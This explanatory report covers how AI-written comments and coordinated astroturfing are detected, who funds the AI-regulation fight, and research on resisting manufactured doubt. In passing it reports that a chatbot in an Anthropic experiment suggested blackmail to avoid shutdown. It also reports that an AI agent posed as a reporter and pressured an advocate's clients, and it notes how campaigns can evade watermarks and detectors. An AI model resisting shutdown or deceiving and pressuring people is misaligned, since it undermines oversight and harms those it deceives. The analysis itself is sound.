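An AI company can make its own models' text easier to recognise with a watermark, a hidden pattern in the choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains the method, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. An LLM picks one word at a time, and often several would do equally well, such as "overcast" and "grey" in a sentence about the weather. A random number normally settles the choice, but watermarking uses a secret key and the preceding few words. Readers don't notice the pattern, but someone with the key can check whether the words match the key better than chance would explain.

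Each word choice provides only a little evidence, so short passages are harder to identify. Factual passages are also harder to identify, because they leave the model fewer word choices.

Detection rates for the SynthID watermark vary widely between studies. *BiMark* (2025) reports detecting it in 97% of 50-token passages (a token is a word or part of a word). After heavy rewording, the rate fell to 50% at that length but was still 97% at 300 tokens. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) reports a detection rate of 20% and false positives on 5.4% of human texts, including a standard typing-test sentence. Given these inconsistent results, an agency shouldn't reject a comment solely because a detector finds a watermark.

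According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, approved organisations, including regulators, can already use the company's watermark detector. But it only works on text from Claude, and a campaign that runs a downloaded model on its own computers may leave no watermark. So a missing watermark doesn't show that a person wrote the text.

Finding a watermark doesn't show that the commenter is fake. If a Polish speaker asks Claude to translate a comment into English, the translation will carry the watermark because Claude chose every word.

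### What a flagged comment means

Suppose an agency receives 20,000 comments and runs them through a detector that catches 90% of AI-written text and wrongly flags 1% of human text.

| Kind of comment | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fake and AI-written | 1,000 | 900 |
| From real people who used AI | 4,000 | 3,600 |
| From real people without AI | 15,000 | 150 |
| Total | 20,000 | 4,650 |

Only 900 of the 4,650 flagged comments, or 19%, are fake. A detector that identified AI-written text perfectly would hardly do better, because it would flag all 5,000 AI-written comments, of which 20% are fake. If the agency threw out everything the first detector flagged, it would discard comments from 3,750 real people along with the 900 fakes.

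The true share of fakes among flagged comments could easily be lower, because campaigners, unlike honest commenters, have a reason to disguise AI text. If the detector caught only half the fakes, 12% of the flagged comments would be fake.

Desai and colleagues' method may help a little, because it identifies who wrote the prose separately from who had the ideas. In a sample of 860 documents, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly credited the ideas to a human in 99% of the cases where an AI had written up or polished a person's ideas. This could help distinguish someone who had an LLM tidy up a complaint from an operator who had it invent one. But a smoker who used Philip Morris's letter-writing tool might sincerely hold an opinion even though the tool supplied all the arguments for it.

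Detectors are better at estimating how many comments involved AI than at judging individual ones. An agency that knows its detector's error rates can correct for them:

share written with AI = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (share of AI text caught − false positive rate)

In the example, the detector flags 23.25% of the comments. The formula gives (23.25 − 1) / (90 − 1), or 25%, which is the correct share.

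In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) applied a more elaborate correction to 5.1 million web pages, using pages from before 2022 to help measure false positives. An agency could use old public comments in the same way. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text by August 2026, so a similar share of public comments containing such text wouldn't by itself suggest a campaign.

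The cost of such a check is modest. At the prices Desai and colleagues give, checking 20,000 documents of average length would cost about $540 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and about $7,500 with Pangram.

### Was it coordinated?

Investigators can detect coordination by looking for accounts or submissions that behave too much alike, whether a person or an AI wrote the text. As *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) explains, they first list what each account did, such as posting a message or sharing a link. They then connect accounts that did the same things, often at nearly the same time, and look for clusters. The method assumes that people acting independently will usually behave somewhat differently.

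Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, tested a simple detection method on campaigns that Twitter had exposed and one by South Korea's secret service. They connected two accounts if both posted the same message within one minute, or if both reposted the same messages within one minute at least ten times. They counted an account as detected if it had any such connection. Across the 33 campaigns with at least 50,000 tweets, the method detected an average of 74% of the accounts.

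Schoch and colleagues measured false positives using ordinary users from the targeted countries who tweeted about as often as the campaign accounts. In one comparison, these users had also joined the same debates. For the Russian campaign aimed at Americans, the method caught more than 80% of the campaign accounts and wrongly flagged about 1% of ordinary American users. It also distinguished astroturfing from a genuine German campaign for Covid vaccination, whose participants coordinated their messages no more than ordinary users did.

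These figures could be too favourable, because Twitter may have used similar methods to find the campaigns. The South Korean case is a useful check, since its account names came from the laptops of secret service agents.

Schoch and colleagues think astroturfers are easy to spot because they are paid staff who don't much care about the cause, so they copy text, post from several accounts at once and work office hours. An LLM removes the need to copy, and software can post at any hour. *TeleTwin* (2026), which describes a simulated version of Telegram for testing detection methods, notes that LLMs make it easy to avoid older signals, such as many accounts posting the same content. It also cites an experiment in which bot detectors trained on older data lost accuracy against a simulated network of LLM-driven accounts.

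Many operators still don't vary their text, so searching for copies remains worthwhile. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) examined 734,173 Chinese-language accounts on X that had published 495 million coordinated posts between May 2024 and March 2026. It looked specifically for identical or nearly identical text.

Even when every text is different, investigators can compare what the accounts do. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) found groups of accounts that promoted the same website, had similar usernames, used the same synthetic voices or posted within five minutes of each other. *TeleTwin* combines bursts of activity with similarity of meaning between differently worded messages in a single score. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) looks at how an account's behaviour changes over time. For public consultations,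 the most useful evidence may be network addresses and records of how someone filled in the form, which British officials used to identify the vaping responses.

Operators can disguise some of these signals too, and coordinated accounts already vary their posting times. The signals that stay useful longest will probably be those that cost money to hide, such as thousands of accounts sharing a few network addresses. But usually only the platform or agency can see those addresses, so outside researchers have to trust what it reports or work with weaker evidence.

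Coordination also isn't proof of deception. Friends of the Earth members who send the same form letter are coordinating openly, and so is a trade union. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) points out that researchers can detect coordination well but have had only limited success in telling authentic coordination from inauthentic. An agency can use a cluster of similar comments to decide where to look, but it still has to find out whether the senders are real and knew what they were sending.

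### Did the named person send it?

The most direct way to check whether people sent the messages attributed to them is to ask them. The Southern California air district asked 172 supposed opponents of its gas heater rules, and three of the five who replied knew nothing about the emails sent in their names. That is 60%, but such a small sample is consistent with a false attribution rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

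If only 15% of the emails were falsely attributed, there would be about a 3% chance that three or more of five randomly chosen senders would deny writing theirs. If 95% were falsely attributed, there would be about a 2% chance that three or fewer would. Statisticians conventionally rule out rates that would make the observed result much less likely than this. The limits of 15% and 95% correspond to about 3,000 and 19,000 of the roughly 20,000 emails the district received.

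Even this range assumes that the five people who replied were typical, and 167 others didn't reply. The share of fakes among all 172 could be anywhere from under 2%, if all 167 sent their emails, to 99%, if none did. People whose names were stolen may have been more likely to reply because they were angry, while those who did send a message had less reason to. Some fakes may also have used dead email addresses, which would keep them from being counted.

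Contacting more people in the same way wouldn't solve this. If the agency had written to all 20,000 and the same share had replied, it would have had about 580 answers, enough for a precise estimate, but the estimate would still describe only the kind of people who answer such emails.

The agency could settle the matter with a random sample of about 400 emails, provided it got an answer about nearly all of them. Staff would need to try telephone calls, letters and perhaps visits, and to show each person the exact message. They should ask whether the person wrote it or authorised somebody else to send it, as the district's staff did according to GovTech, because a supporter may have agreed to a campaign without seeing the final text. A sample of 400 gives a margin of error of about five percentage points. If staff couldn't resolve 40 cases, the result would be uncertain by a further ten points,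 so following up unresolved cases matters more than enlarging the sample.

A smaller sample would be enough to rule out widespread forgery. If staff reached all the people named as senders of 60 randomly chosen emails and everyone confirmed their message, the agency could be fairly confident that fewer than about 5% of all the emails were falsely attributed.

### Who paid?

Software may be able to identify who wrote a text, but the text alone can't show who paid for it. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 could name the writers of 55% of 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from the text alone. The model did much better with people whose writing it had probably seen often in training. Identifying writers this way might expose a well-known lobbyist who ghostwrites letters for other people to sign, but it could also expose honest commenters who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

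Investigators need contracts, invoices, lobbying records or insiders to identify who paid for a campaign. In Southern California, public records led reporters to CiviClick, but not to the campaign's funder. Environmental groups asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate possible fraud, but neither had opened a formal investigation when Takemura reported on the case.

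## Is the debate over AI risk being shaped by manufactured doubt?

The AI industry has spent heavily on the politics of regulation, but there is much less evidence that it has manufactured doubt about AI's risks. Much of the advertising that investigators have traced concerns other subjects, such as competition with China or candidates' loyalty to Donald Trump. Some contractors for industry-backed groups have worked in secret, and one apparently used a news site that was written mostly by AI and had very few readers.

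### Telling manufactured doubt from honest dissent

Four signs suggest that an argument comes from a doubt campaign: its sponsor is hidden, some of its supposed supporters don't exist, its supporters repeat objections that have already been answered, or they demand conclusive proof of harm while offering little proof of safety.

Philosophers have paid most attention to the burden of proof. *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt* (Biddle and Leuschner, 2015) bases its account on "inductive risk", the risk of drawing the wrong conclusion from the evidence. A regulator who restricts a harmless chemical needlessly costs its makers money, and one who permits a harmful chemical exposes the public to harm. Demanding stronger proof makes the first mistake rarer and the second more common. The tobacco industry's proposal to ignore any study in which exposure didn't at least double the risk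 would have had this effect.

On their account, dissent damages science if four conditions hold together:

1. Wrongly rejecting the claim of harm would have severe consequences.
2. The dissenting research breaks the established standards of its field.
3. The dissenters are much less willing to accept risks to producers than risks to the public.
4. Those two kinds of risk fall mostly on different people.

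De Melo-Martín and Intemann argue in *The Fight Against Doubt* that the usual criteria for identifying bad dissent are flawed, and that campaigns against dissent can make matters worse. Their earlier paper, *Are there limits to scientists' obligations to seek and engage dissenters?* (2014), rejects two popular tests, one requiring dissenters to respond to criticism and the other requiring them to share some standards with the scientists they disagree with.

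Such tests could give the wrong result. Someone who thinks a field's methods are faulty can't be expected to accept them first, and a scientist who has answered the same objection for ten years may reasonably stop. A company could even use the tests against its critics, by accusing the lone toxicologist who links its product to cancer of ignoring the company's replies.

Miller, in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* (2021), defends the idea of a test for inappropriate dissent. Its conditions include an unjust distribution of the risks of error and standards of evidence outside the accepted range. But applying the test requires deciding what is unjust and which range is accepted, and the two sides of a real controversy will probably disagree about both.

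The objection is much weaker against the tests for hidden sponsors and invented speakers. An investigator can find out that a speaker doesn't exist without deciding who is right about the science, and honest dissenters don't need to invent people who agree with them. But these tests detect only deception, and an argument made by a fake person with a secret sponsor can still be correct.

### Why AI risk is harder to judge than tobacco

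The worst outcomes people fear from AI, such as humans losing control of it, haven't happened, so researchers can't measure them the way epidemiologists measured lung cancer rates in smokers and non-smokers. The evidence comes from laboratory tests, smaller incidents and arguments about how future systems will behave. In one Anthropic experiment, a chatbot suggested that it could resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. This could be an early warning, or it could mostly reflect the contrived situation the researchers put it in.

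Experts also disagree openly. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species, but it cites no survey for this. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Many gave outcomes as bad as human extinction at least a small chance, although more expected good outcomes than bad ones. A person can consistently hold both views, because a danger can be possible without being imminent. The survey is several years old, and the field has changed enormously since.

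The *International AI Safety Report*, written by a large panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats harms such as AI-enabled fraud and fake sexual images as established, but describes expert opinion on loss of control as divided. It says governments face an "evidence dilemma", because they risk acting too early on weak evidence or waiting for strong evidence until it is too late.

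Biddle and Leuschner's account is hard to apply here. Wrongly dismissing a catastrophic risk would certainly cause severe harm, much of it to the public. But their second condition requires dissenters to violate established standards, and the study of catastrophic AI risk has few. It is also unclear who the dissenters are, because a researcher who calls extinction a fantasy and one who calls it likely both disagree with many colleagues.

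Both sides can also shift the burden of proof. Someone who opposes a safety law can ask for proof that AI will cause a catastrophe, and someone who supports a ban can ask for proof that no future system will ever escape control. Neither can be proved in advance. It would be fairer to ask how much evidence would justify a particular measure. Publishing its safety tests would cost a company much less than closing down, so requiring publication should take less evidence.

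### The tobacco comparison

In his 2018 paper *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool*, Seth Baum, director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute think tank, suggested that AI companies might one day copy the tobacco industry by promoting scepticism about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. He thought most of this scepticism was honest, but that companies could gain a strong profit motive to encourage it if governments threatened to regulate them. Such a campaign would probably work well because the subject is uncertain and there are plenty of genuine sceptics to promote. John Hill found the same conditions in 1953.

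In *October Newsletter*, Baum presented this paper as a statement of the problem and a companion paper, *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, as a set of solutions. The second title illustrates the difficulty that worries de Melo-Martín and Intemann. If nobody knows whether superintelligence would be catastrophic, it is hard to say which claims about it are misinformation.

Baum was right about the motive and the money, but the prediction fits the industry's leaders poorly. Tobacco executives denied that anyone had proved their product dangerous, whereas the heads of several leading AI companies have publicly warned that AI could be catastrophic. A company would struggle to campaign on the message that the science is unsettled when its own chief executive says the product might kill everyone. The industry's political groups have mostly argued that regulation would be costly or would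 help China, which they can do without claiming that AI is safe. The tobacco industry also relied heavily on arguments of this kind.

Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla argued in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021) that large technology companies, like tobacco companies before them, fund university research partly to look responsible, influence which questions academics ask and find researchers who will take their side.

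Technology companies have ordinary reasons to fund computer science, since they use the results and hire the students. They also publish research that makes their products look dangerous. Anthropic, for example, published the blackmail experiment. Campaigners at a 2026 California event for online creators recommended company papers as a source of ideas for videos about AI risk.

AI companies could still distort the field by funding honest research. The tobacco industry gained from Wilhelm Hueper's sound work on asbestos, which drew attention away from cigarettes. An AI company might similarly prefer to fund work on future catastrophes rather than on harms it is causing now. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, complained to The Philadelphia Inquirer that money on both sides of the catastrophe debate had polarised the field when AI's effects on civil rights needed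 more attention. These concerns are a reason to examine who funds what, but they don't show that anybody has falsified a result.

### Who is paying?

The best-funded group is Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates). It launched in August 2025 with backing from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and planned to support AI-friendly politicians of both parties (Fortune, 2025). It wants light regulation, preferably from the federal government rather than the states.

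| Group | What it supports | Money reported | Known donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future and affiliates | Lighter regulation | $125 million raised in the second half of 2025 | Brockman, Andreessen Horowitz and other investors, and the AI company Perplexity |
| Build American AI | Federal rules instead of state ones | Planned a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign | Need not name them |
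| Public First Action | AI safety and transparency rules | More than $50 million in hand in April 2026 | Anthropic, $20 million |
| Future of Life Institute's media programme | Content about AI safety | Planned $100,000 a month | The institute itself |

NOTUS (2026) reported the $125 million figure, which comes from Leading the Future itself and includes affiliated nonprofits. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) found $50.8 million in federal filings, including $12.5 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Some of the difference probably went to nonprofits that don't have to disclose their donors, such as Build American AI. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) describes Build American AI as a "dark money" organisation for that reason.

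Supporters of regulation use the same kind of structure. Public First Action is also a nonprofit that doesn't have to report its donors. According to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), it had disclosed only Anthropic's gift, so more than half of its cash must have come from donors the public can't identify. Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go towards elections, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the connected super PACs (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026). So this is partly a fight between people at rival AI companies, and it would be misleading to describe it as the industry against everyone else.

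Philanthropists also funded much of the AI safety movement. Over the past decade, wealthy technology donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on nonprofits and grants intended to persuade elite institutions to take extinction risk seriously. Two of the most influential, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic. This is a conflict of interest, though it doesn't make their concern insincere.

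The two super PAC networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, according to Sledge's analysis of federal records. They spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-sponsored a law to regulate AI. Piper (2026) argues in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that Leading the Future's attacks on Bores backfired because he gained support after they began. The attacks may have helped him by making him famous, although Public First's allies were also spending on the race.

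Many of the networks' adverts had little to do with AI. Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. One told voters in Utah that a Democrat had "fought back against MAGA", and another told voters in Texas that a Republican was a "MAGA warrior", neither of which could change how worried anyone was about AI.

These adverts could still influence politicians. A legislator who sees a colleague face millions of dollars in attacks after sponsoring an AI bill may avoid the subject, even if every voter still believes AI is dangerous. This would be intimidation, which doesn't depend on doubt. So far it seems to have had limited success. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) concluded after the June primaries that candidates who wanted safety regulation were "far from silenced", and only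 5% of the networks' direct spending went to competitive races in the general election.

### Paid influencers

Build American AI has paid for messages that many viewers would take for somebody's own opinion. In 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz was offered money to join one of its campaigns and wrote about it for WIRED instead. According to Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the industry, marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video that presented China's technological rise as a threat. This message encourages people to fear China's rise more than the risks of AI, though it concerns a real issue and doesn't deny that AI is risky.

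Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* describes a larger operation. Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, a group that investigates AI companies. A Model Republic reporter followed shortened links in posts on X and found that they passed through a tracking address associated with Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays influencers for clicks. The reporter traced the links to more than 80 influencers and at least two dozen campaigns about AI. Most of the posts didn't mention a sponsor, though one disclosed that it was an advert and named Build American AI.

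The link evidence is good because many of the links led to pages whose addresses named Urban Legend as the source of the traffic. It doesn't identify the client for most of the campaigns, and Urban Legend declined to comment. The most common messages attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" or defended the Trump administration's position on selling chips to China. Of the articles the influencers promoted, a few attacked "AI doomers", a dismissive name for people who fear that AI will cause a catastrophe, but three took a cautious view of AI.

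Safety groups also pay influencers. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, sponsored an episode of the YouTube series SciShow that got 1.8 million views, while all the videos on its own channel over two years got about 8,000. The Future of Life Institute, another safety nonprofit, has funded 30 media projects. A fellowship in Berkeley supported creators for eight weeks on condition that 60% of the content they made in that time was about AI's effects on society.

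These groups discussed their sponsorship openly with The Philadelphia Inquirer, whereas Model Republic had to reconstruct Urban Legend's campaigns from web addresses. That openness is important, but viewers who don't read the newspaper benefit only if the video itself names the sponsor. The creators may also keep some independence. Even after the sponsored episode, Hank Green, the YouTuber behind SciShow, leans towards thinking it's "silly to think AI would kill us".

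### An AI reporter called Michael Chen

The clearest case of synthetic advocacy in the debate came to light in April 2026. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, received an email from a Michael Chen requesting an interview about a Tennessee AI bill for a site called The Wire by Acutus. Chen would accept only written answers. Johnston (2026), in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, could find no reporter by that name.

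Johnston ran the site's 94 articles through the detector Pangram, which classified 69% as fully AI-written and 28% as partly so. The site's own code is stronger evidence, since it contained a button to generate a story draft, questions for an "AI interviewer" and a place to review interviews that a software agent had submitted.

Records left open on the site also showed that people did little work. After someone dealt with the first problem the AI editor flagged, finishing the rest typically took 44 seconds and publishing took another ten. In 42 cases, the AI editor concluded that the article still needed revision. In the cost model, Musser assumed that propagandists would pay a human to review drafts, but these operators used almost no human review.

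The agent also obtained quotes from real people. Joseph Fuller, a Harvard Business School professor, answered its questions believing that Acutus was the work of independent journalists. Campaigns have always found it hard to recruit credible experts, but an invented reporter can use experts' credibility without persuading or paying them. Acutus could also put pressure on people. For an article about an AI safety advocate, it asked the clients of the advocate's video business whether they intended to keep working with the firm.

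Johnston linked Acutus to the super PAC Leading the Future through a public relations firm, Novus Public Affairs. Novus's president had promoted Acutus articles, and its listed clients included a consulting firm whose chief executive co-founded the super PAC. Futurism's *Pressing Matter* reasonably called this "not a smoking gun". The link became much firmer when Leading the Future said, in a statement reproduced by Obsolete, that a third-party vendor appeared to have used Acutus without the super PAC's knowledge and that it had ended the vendor's contract. The statement supports a connection between the vendor and Acutus, but not the claim that the super PAC or OpenAI ordered the articles.

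OpenAI has said that it has no corporate affiliation with Leading the Future and has not funded it, and that Brockman's donations are personal. Obsolete is sceptical that the distinction means much, because OpenAI's head of global affairs helped set up the group. That may be a fair point about influence, but it isn't evidence of who knew about Acutus.

About 15% of the Acutus articles, or roughly 14, concerned AI. The others covered subjects from pharmacy reform to Senate races, and many favoured interests on Novus's client list. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) calls the site a "dismal failure" with almost no traffic, and says it published nothing new after Johnston exposed it. The operators had also made the site easy for AI systems to read. If they hoped to influence chatbots, the lack of human readers wouldn't have mattered much, but there is no evidence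 that they succeeded.

### Fake Americans on both sides

In November 2026 Johnston reported on more than 400 apparently fake accounts on X, Bluesky and Reddit. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* says the accounts had posted thousands of times over the previous year, mainly to defend the chip maker Nvidia and oppose limits on its exports to China. They also attacked Anthropic for its views on safety and dismissed worries about AI.

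This comes closer to a classic doubt campaign, because invented people were telling the public not to worry. Nvidia told the Midas Project that it had tried and failed to identify the source, and nobody has shown that Nvidia paid for the posts. It's also unclear whether an AI wrote them, since six accounts defended Nvidia's chief executive in almost the same words, and an LLM would make that repetition easy to avoid.

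Other fake Americans have argued against the AI industry. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* describes ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that were used to write social media comments opposing the data centres AI companies depend on. The operators wrote their prompts in Chinese and posed as Americans from various backgrounds. Among other things, they claimed that data centres were raising families' electricity bills. The campaign doesn't appear to have been effective, according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026).

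Whether data centres raise electricity bills depends on local power markets, not on the nationality of someone who repeats the claim. But Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026), in *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, expected OpenAI's report to strengthen claims that foreigners were meddling in the debate. A developer could use a small, failed foreign campaign to discredit residents who have good reasons to object to a data centre next door.

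People can also impersonate their opponents to make them look bad. Lorenz and Johnston connected Build American AI to two X accounts, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer", the second of which posed as an extreme opponent of AI. "John Doomer" replied to a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle, two weeks before an attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive. People linked to the super PAC have blamed such language for attacks like this. If the connection is right, this is worse than ordinary astroturfing, because the fake account was meant to discredit real opponents of AI.

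These cases are few, and their known audiences are small. None involved anything like the 80,000 comments in the European tobacco consultation. Better-hidden campaigns may exist, but the available evidence doesn't support the claim that synthetic advocacy has changed an AI law.

AI developers are in an unusual position because they have a stake in the debate and also supply the tools for influencing it. OpenAI's rules forbid using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and it has banned accounts that argued against data centres. Nobody outside knows which company's model wrote the Acutus articles, but if the model was hosted, its developer may have records that would show this. There is no sign that OpenAI's report on the Chinese accounts is wrong, but a developer can choose which of its critics' accounts to investigate, a power tobacco companies did not have over their critics'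 letters.

### Is somebody manufacturing fear?

David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a supposed $1 billion plot by billionaires associated with effective altruism (Fortune (2025)). Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement that funds much AI safety work. Others say that companies exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful, or to obtain rules that smaller rivals can't afford. Leading the Future and its allies direct the accusation about rules mainly at Anthropic.

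These accusations deserve the same scrutiny as the ones against the industry. Safety groups do have wealthy donors, and Anthropic might benefit from some regulations. But a company can benefit from a good law, as seat-belt manufacturers do from seat-belt laws. To show that Anthropic was manufacturing fear, a critic would need evidence that the company knows the risk is smaller than it says.

The limited evidence points slightly the other way. When he resigned from Anthropic in 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade and that this wasn't a marketing stunt. One former employee can't speak for everybody, and sincere people can be wrong, but his statement is hard to explain as advertising because he was leaving the company.

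People competing for an audience provide better examples of exaggeration. Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, said that a video about Anthropic's blackmail experiment flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", using a detail from the company's paper. It then got 10 million views. The detail was real, so this was selective emphasis, much like quoting only the most alarming study on a topic.

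Some safety campaigners may also have hidden their backing. Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* alleges that Humans First, which presents itself as a populist movement, is a vehicle for effective altruists who want to win over conservatives. It says the group's Instagram account once featured almost nobody but staff from associated organisations. Dossier is openly hostile to the movement, and a new group's first members often come from its founders' circle. But if donors did set up the group and conceal their role, that would be astroturfing by the same definition that applies to a tobacco company.

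Neither accusation is supported by documents like the tobacco companies' internal papers. Investigators have found hidden payments and fake speakers, but no memo in which an AI executive privately accepts that the danger is serious and plans to make the public doubt it, or dismisses the danger and plans to frighten people. The tobacco papers took decades to emerge, so the failure to find such a memo is only weak evidence that none exists.

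### What polls can't show

Americans are worried about AI, whatever effect the campaigns have had. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64% of adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% thought development was too slow. A Quinnipiac poll the month before found that 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, as Our World in Data reports in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*.

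People can be concerned about extinction without thinking about it much. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked extinction lowest among worries about AI, below jobs and human relationships. This is compatible with Quinnipiac's result, because Quinnipiac asked about the danger directly, while Seismic had people compare it with other worries.

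The polls can't show whether the industry's campaigns have failed or the safety movement's have succeeded, because measuring a persuasion effect takes a control group, which a national poll doesn't have. Suppose that without any industry advertising, 70% of Americans would have said AI was developing too fast, and that the advertising lowered this to 64%. AP-NORC would have reported the same result if the figure had been 64% all along and the advertising had had no effect.

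Comparing polls over time doesn't solve the problem, because other things change too. Since 2025, AI systems have become far more capable, data centres have gone up near Americans' homes, and news outlets have reported on AI agents breaking into computer systems. Safety groups and industry groups were also advertising during the same months, and the effects of their ads could partly cancel out.

Researchers could get a better answer by randomly choosing which towns or social media users receive a campaign's adverts, then surveying both those who received them and those who didn't. This would still miss a campaign aimed at a few dozen legislators, who might delay an AI bill even if two-thirds of their voters wanted faster action.

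## What helps audiences resist manufactured doubt?

Researchers have tested several ways of protecting audiences in randomised experiments, which can isolate cause and effect in a way that polls can't. The largest effects come from conversations in which an AI uses evidence to argue against a false belief. Telling people how many scientists agree, or warning them about a misleading technique in advance, changes each person's views less but takes much less of their time. Most of these experiments used misleading material from before LLMs were common, so it is uncertain how well the measures would work against AI-written doubt.

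### Telling people how many experts agree

A consensus message states how many experts agree on a finding, for example that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. It is an obvious reply to a campaign that tries to make scientists look divided. According to the Gateway Belief Model, the main theory of how these messages work, people first raise their estimate of expert agreement, which makes them more convinced that the problem is real and more worried about it. Both changes then make them more willing to support public action.

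*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov and colleagues, 2024) reports the full results of the experiment mentioned earlier. One group read a control message, another read the 97% message, and a third read the 97% message and were also told that 88% of scientists agreed that climate change was a crisis. The 97% message raised perceived agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, belief that humans are the main cause by 0.10, worry by 0.05 and support for public action by a negligible 0.02. Adding the 88% figure made no difference to worry or support.

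Researchers disagree about whether the last step of the model happens. Some studies, mostly American, found that consensus messages increased support for climate policy, either directly or through the earlier steps. But a meta-analysis of climate messages, including consensus messages, found no effect on support. The 27-country experiment can't settle this because the researchers measured most beliefs only after the message and so couldn't trace the steps.

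The dispute may be hard to resolve because the expected effect on policy support is so small. Belief in human causation rose about a fifth as much as perceived scientific agreement did. If support for action rose a fifth as much as belief, the effect would be about 0.02, which matches the experiment's estimate. So the Gateway Belief Model could be right about the steps even though a single message has almost no practical effect on policy support. The evidence for the intermediate steps is also weaker than it looks, because researchers can randomly assign the message but not whether people accept it. People who readily accept the 97% figure may be more open to climate policy for other reasons.

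The experiment may have underestimated the effect on the general public. Two-thirds of the participants had a university degree, and on average they already thought 85% of climate scientists agreed. Americans have typically estimated between 57% and 67%. The message worked better on people who started with lower estimates, including those who leaned right or had little trust in climate scientists. This is encouraging because an earlier study found that a consensus message made strong supporters of free markets less accepting of climate science.

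Studies have detected the effect of consensus messages on perceived scientific agreement days and weeks later. But a campaign can attack these messages. In a 2017 experiment by Sander van der Linden and colleagues, people who read about the scientific consensus and then read a text disputing it showed no significant change in their acceptance of climate change.

Messages about expert consensus can be used accurately only where a consensus exists. For a newly regulated chemical with a handful of published studies, there may be no large group of experts to survey. Experts disagree about catastrophic AI risk, and telling audiences so might increase doubt.

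### Warning people in advance

Inoculation means warning people about a misleading technique and showing them a weakened example before they encounter the technique elsewhere. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker, 2017) tested whether inoculation with a tobacco industry example protected people against misleading claims about climate change.

In one experiment with 714 Americans, most participants read a mock news article that gave scientists who reject human-caused warming the same prominence as mainstream ones. Beforehand, some participants read an inoculation message that explained how the tobacco industry had confused the public by staging a debate.

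The second experiment, with 392 Americans, used real text from the Oregon Petition's website. More than 31,000 people with science degrees have signed the petition, which rejects the mainstream view of climate change. A bachelor's degree is enough to sign, and over 99% of the signatories have no expertise in climate science. This inoculation described an old advert in which 20,679 physicians endorsed Lucky Strike cigarettes. It compared the tactic to similar ones in the climate debate but didn't mention the petition.

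| What participants read | Perceived agreement, news article | Perceived agreement, petition |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading text | 68.9% | 54.5% |
| Misleading text only | 63.5% | 44.5% |
| Inoculation, then misleading text | 70.0% | 51.6% |
| Consensus message, then misleading text | 86.1% | Not tested |

In both experiments, inoculation offset most or all of the damage to perceived agreement. But a consensus message worked much better against the news article, and adding inoculation to that message brought no further gain. In the petition experiment, the average benefit of inoculation fell just short of statistical significance. The evidence was clearer when the researchers accounted for people's politics. The petition mainly influenced strong supporters of free markets, and inoculation protected them.

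Consensus information probably worked well in the first experiment because the article only implied that scientists were divided. The petition, which van der Linden and colleagues had also used, explicitly disputes the consensus. In their experiment, accurate information helped significantly when it came with an inoculation against the petition's tactic.

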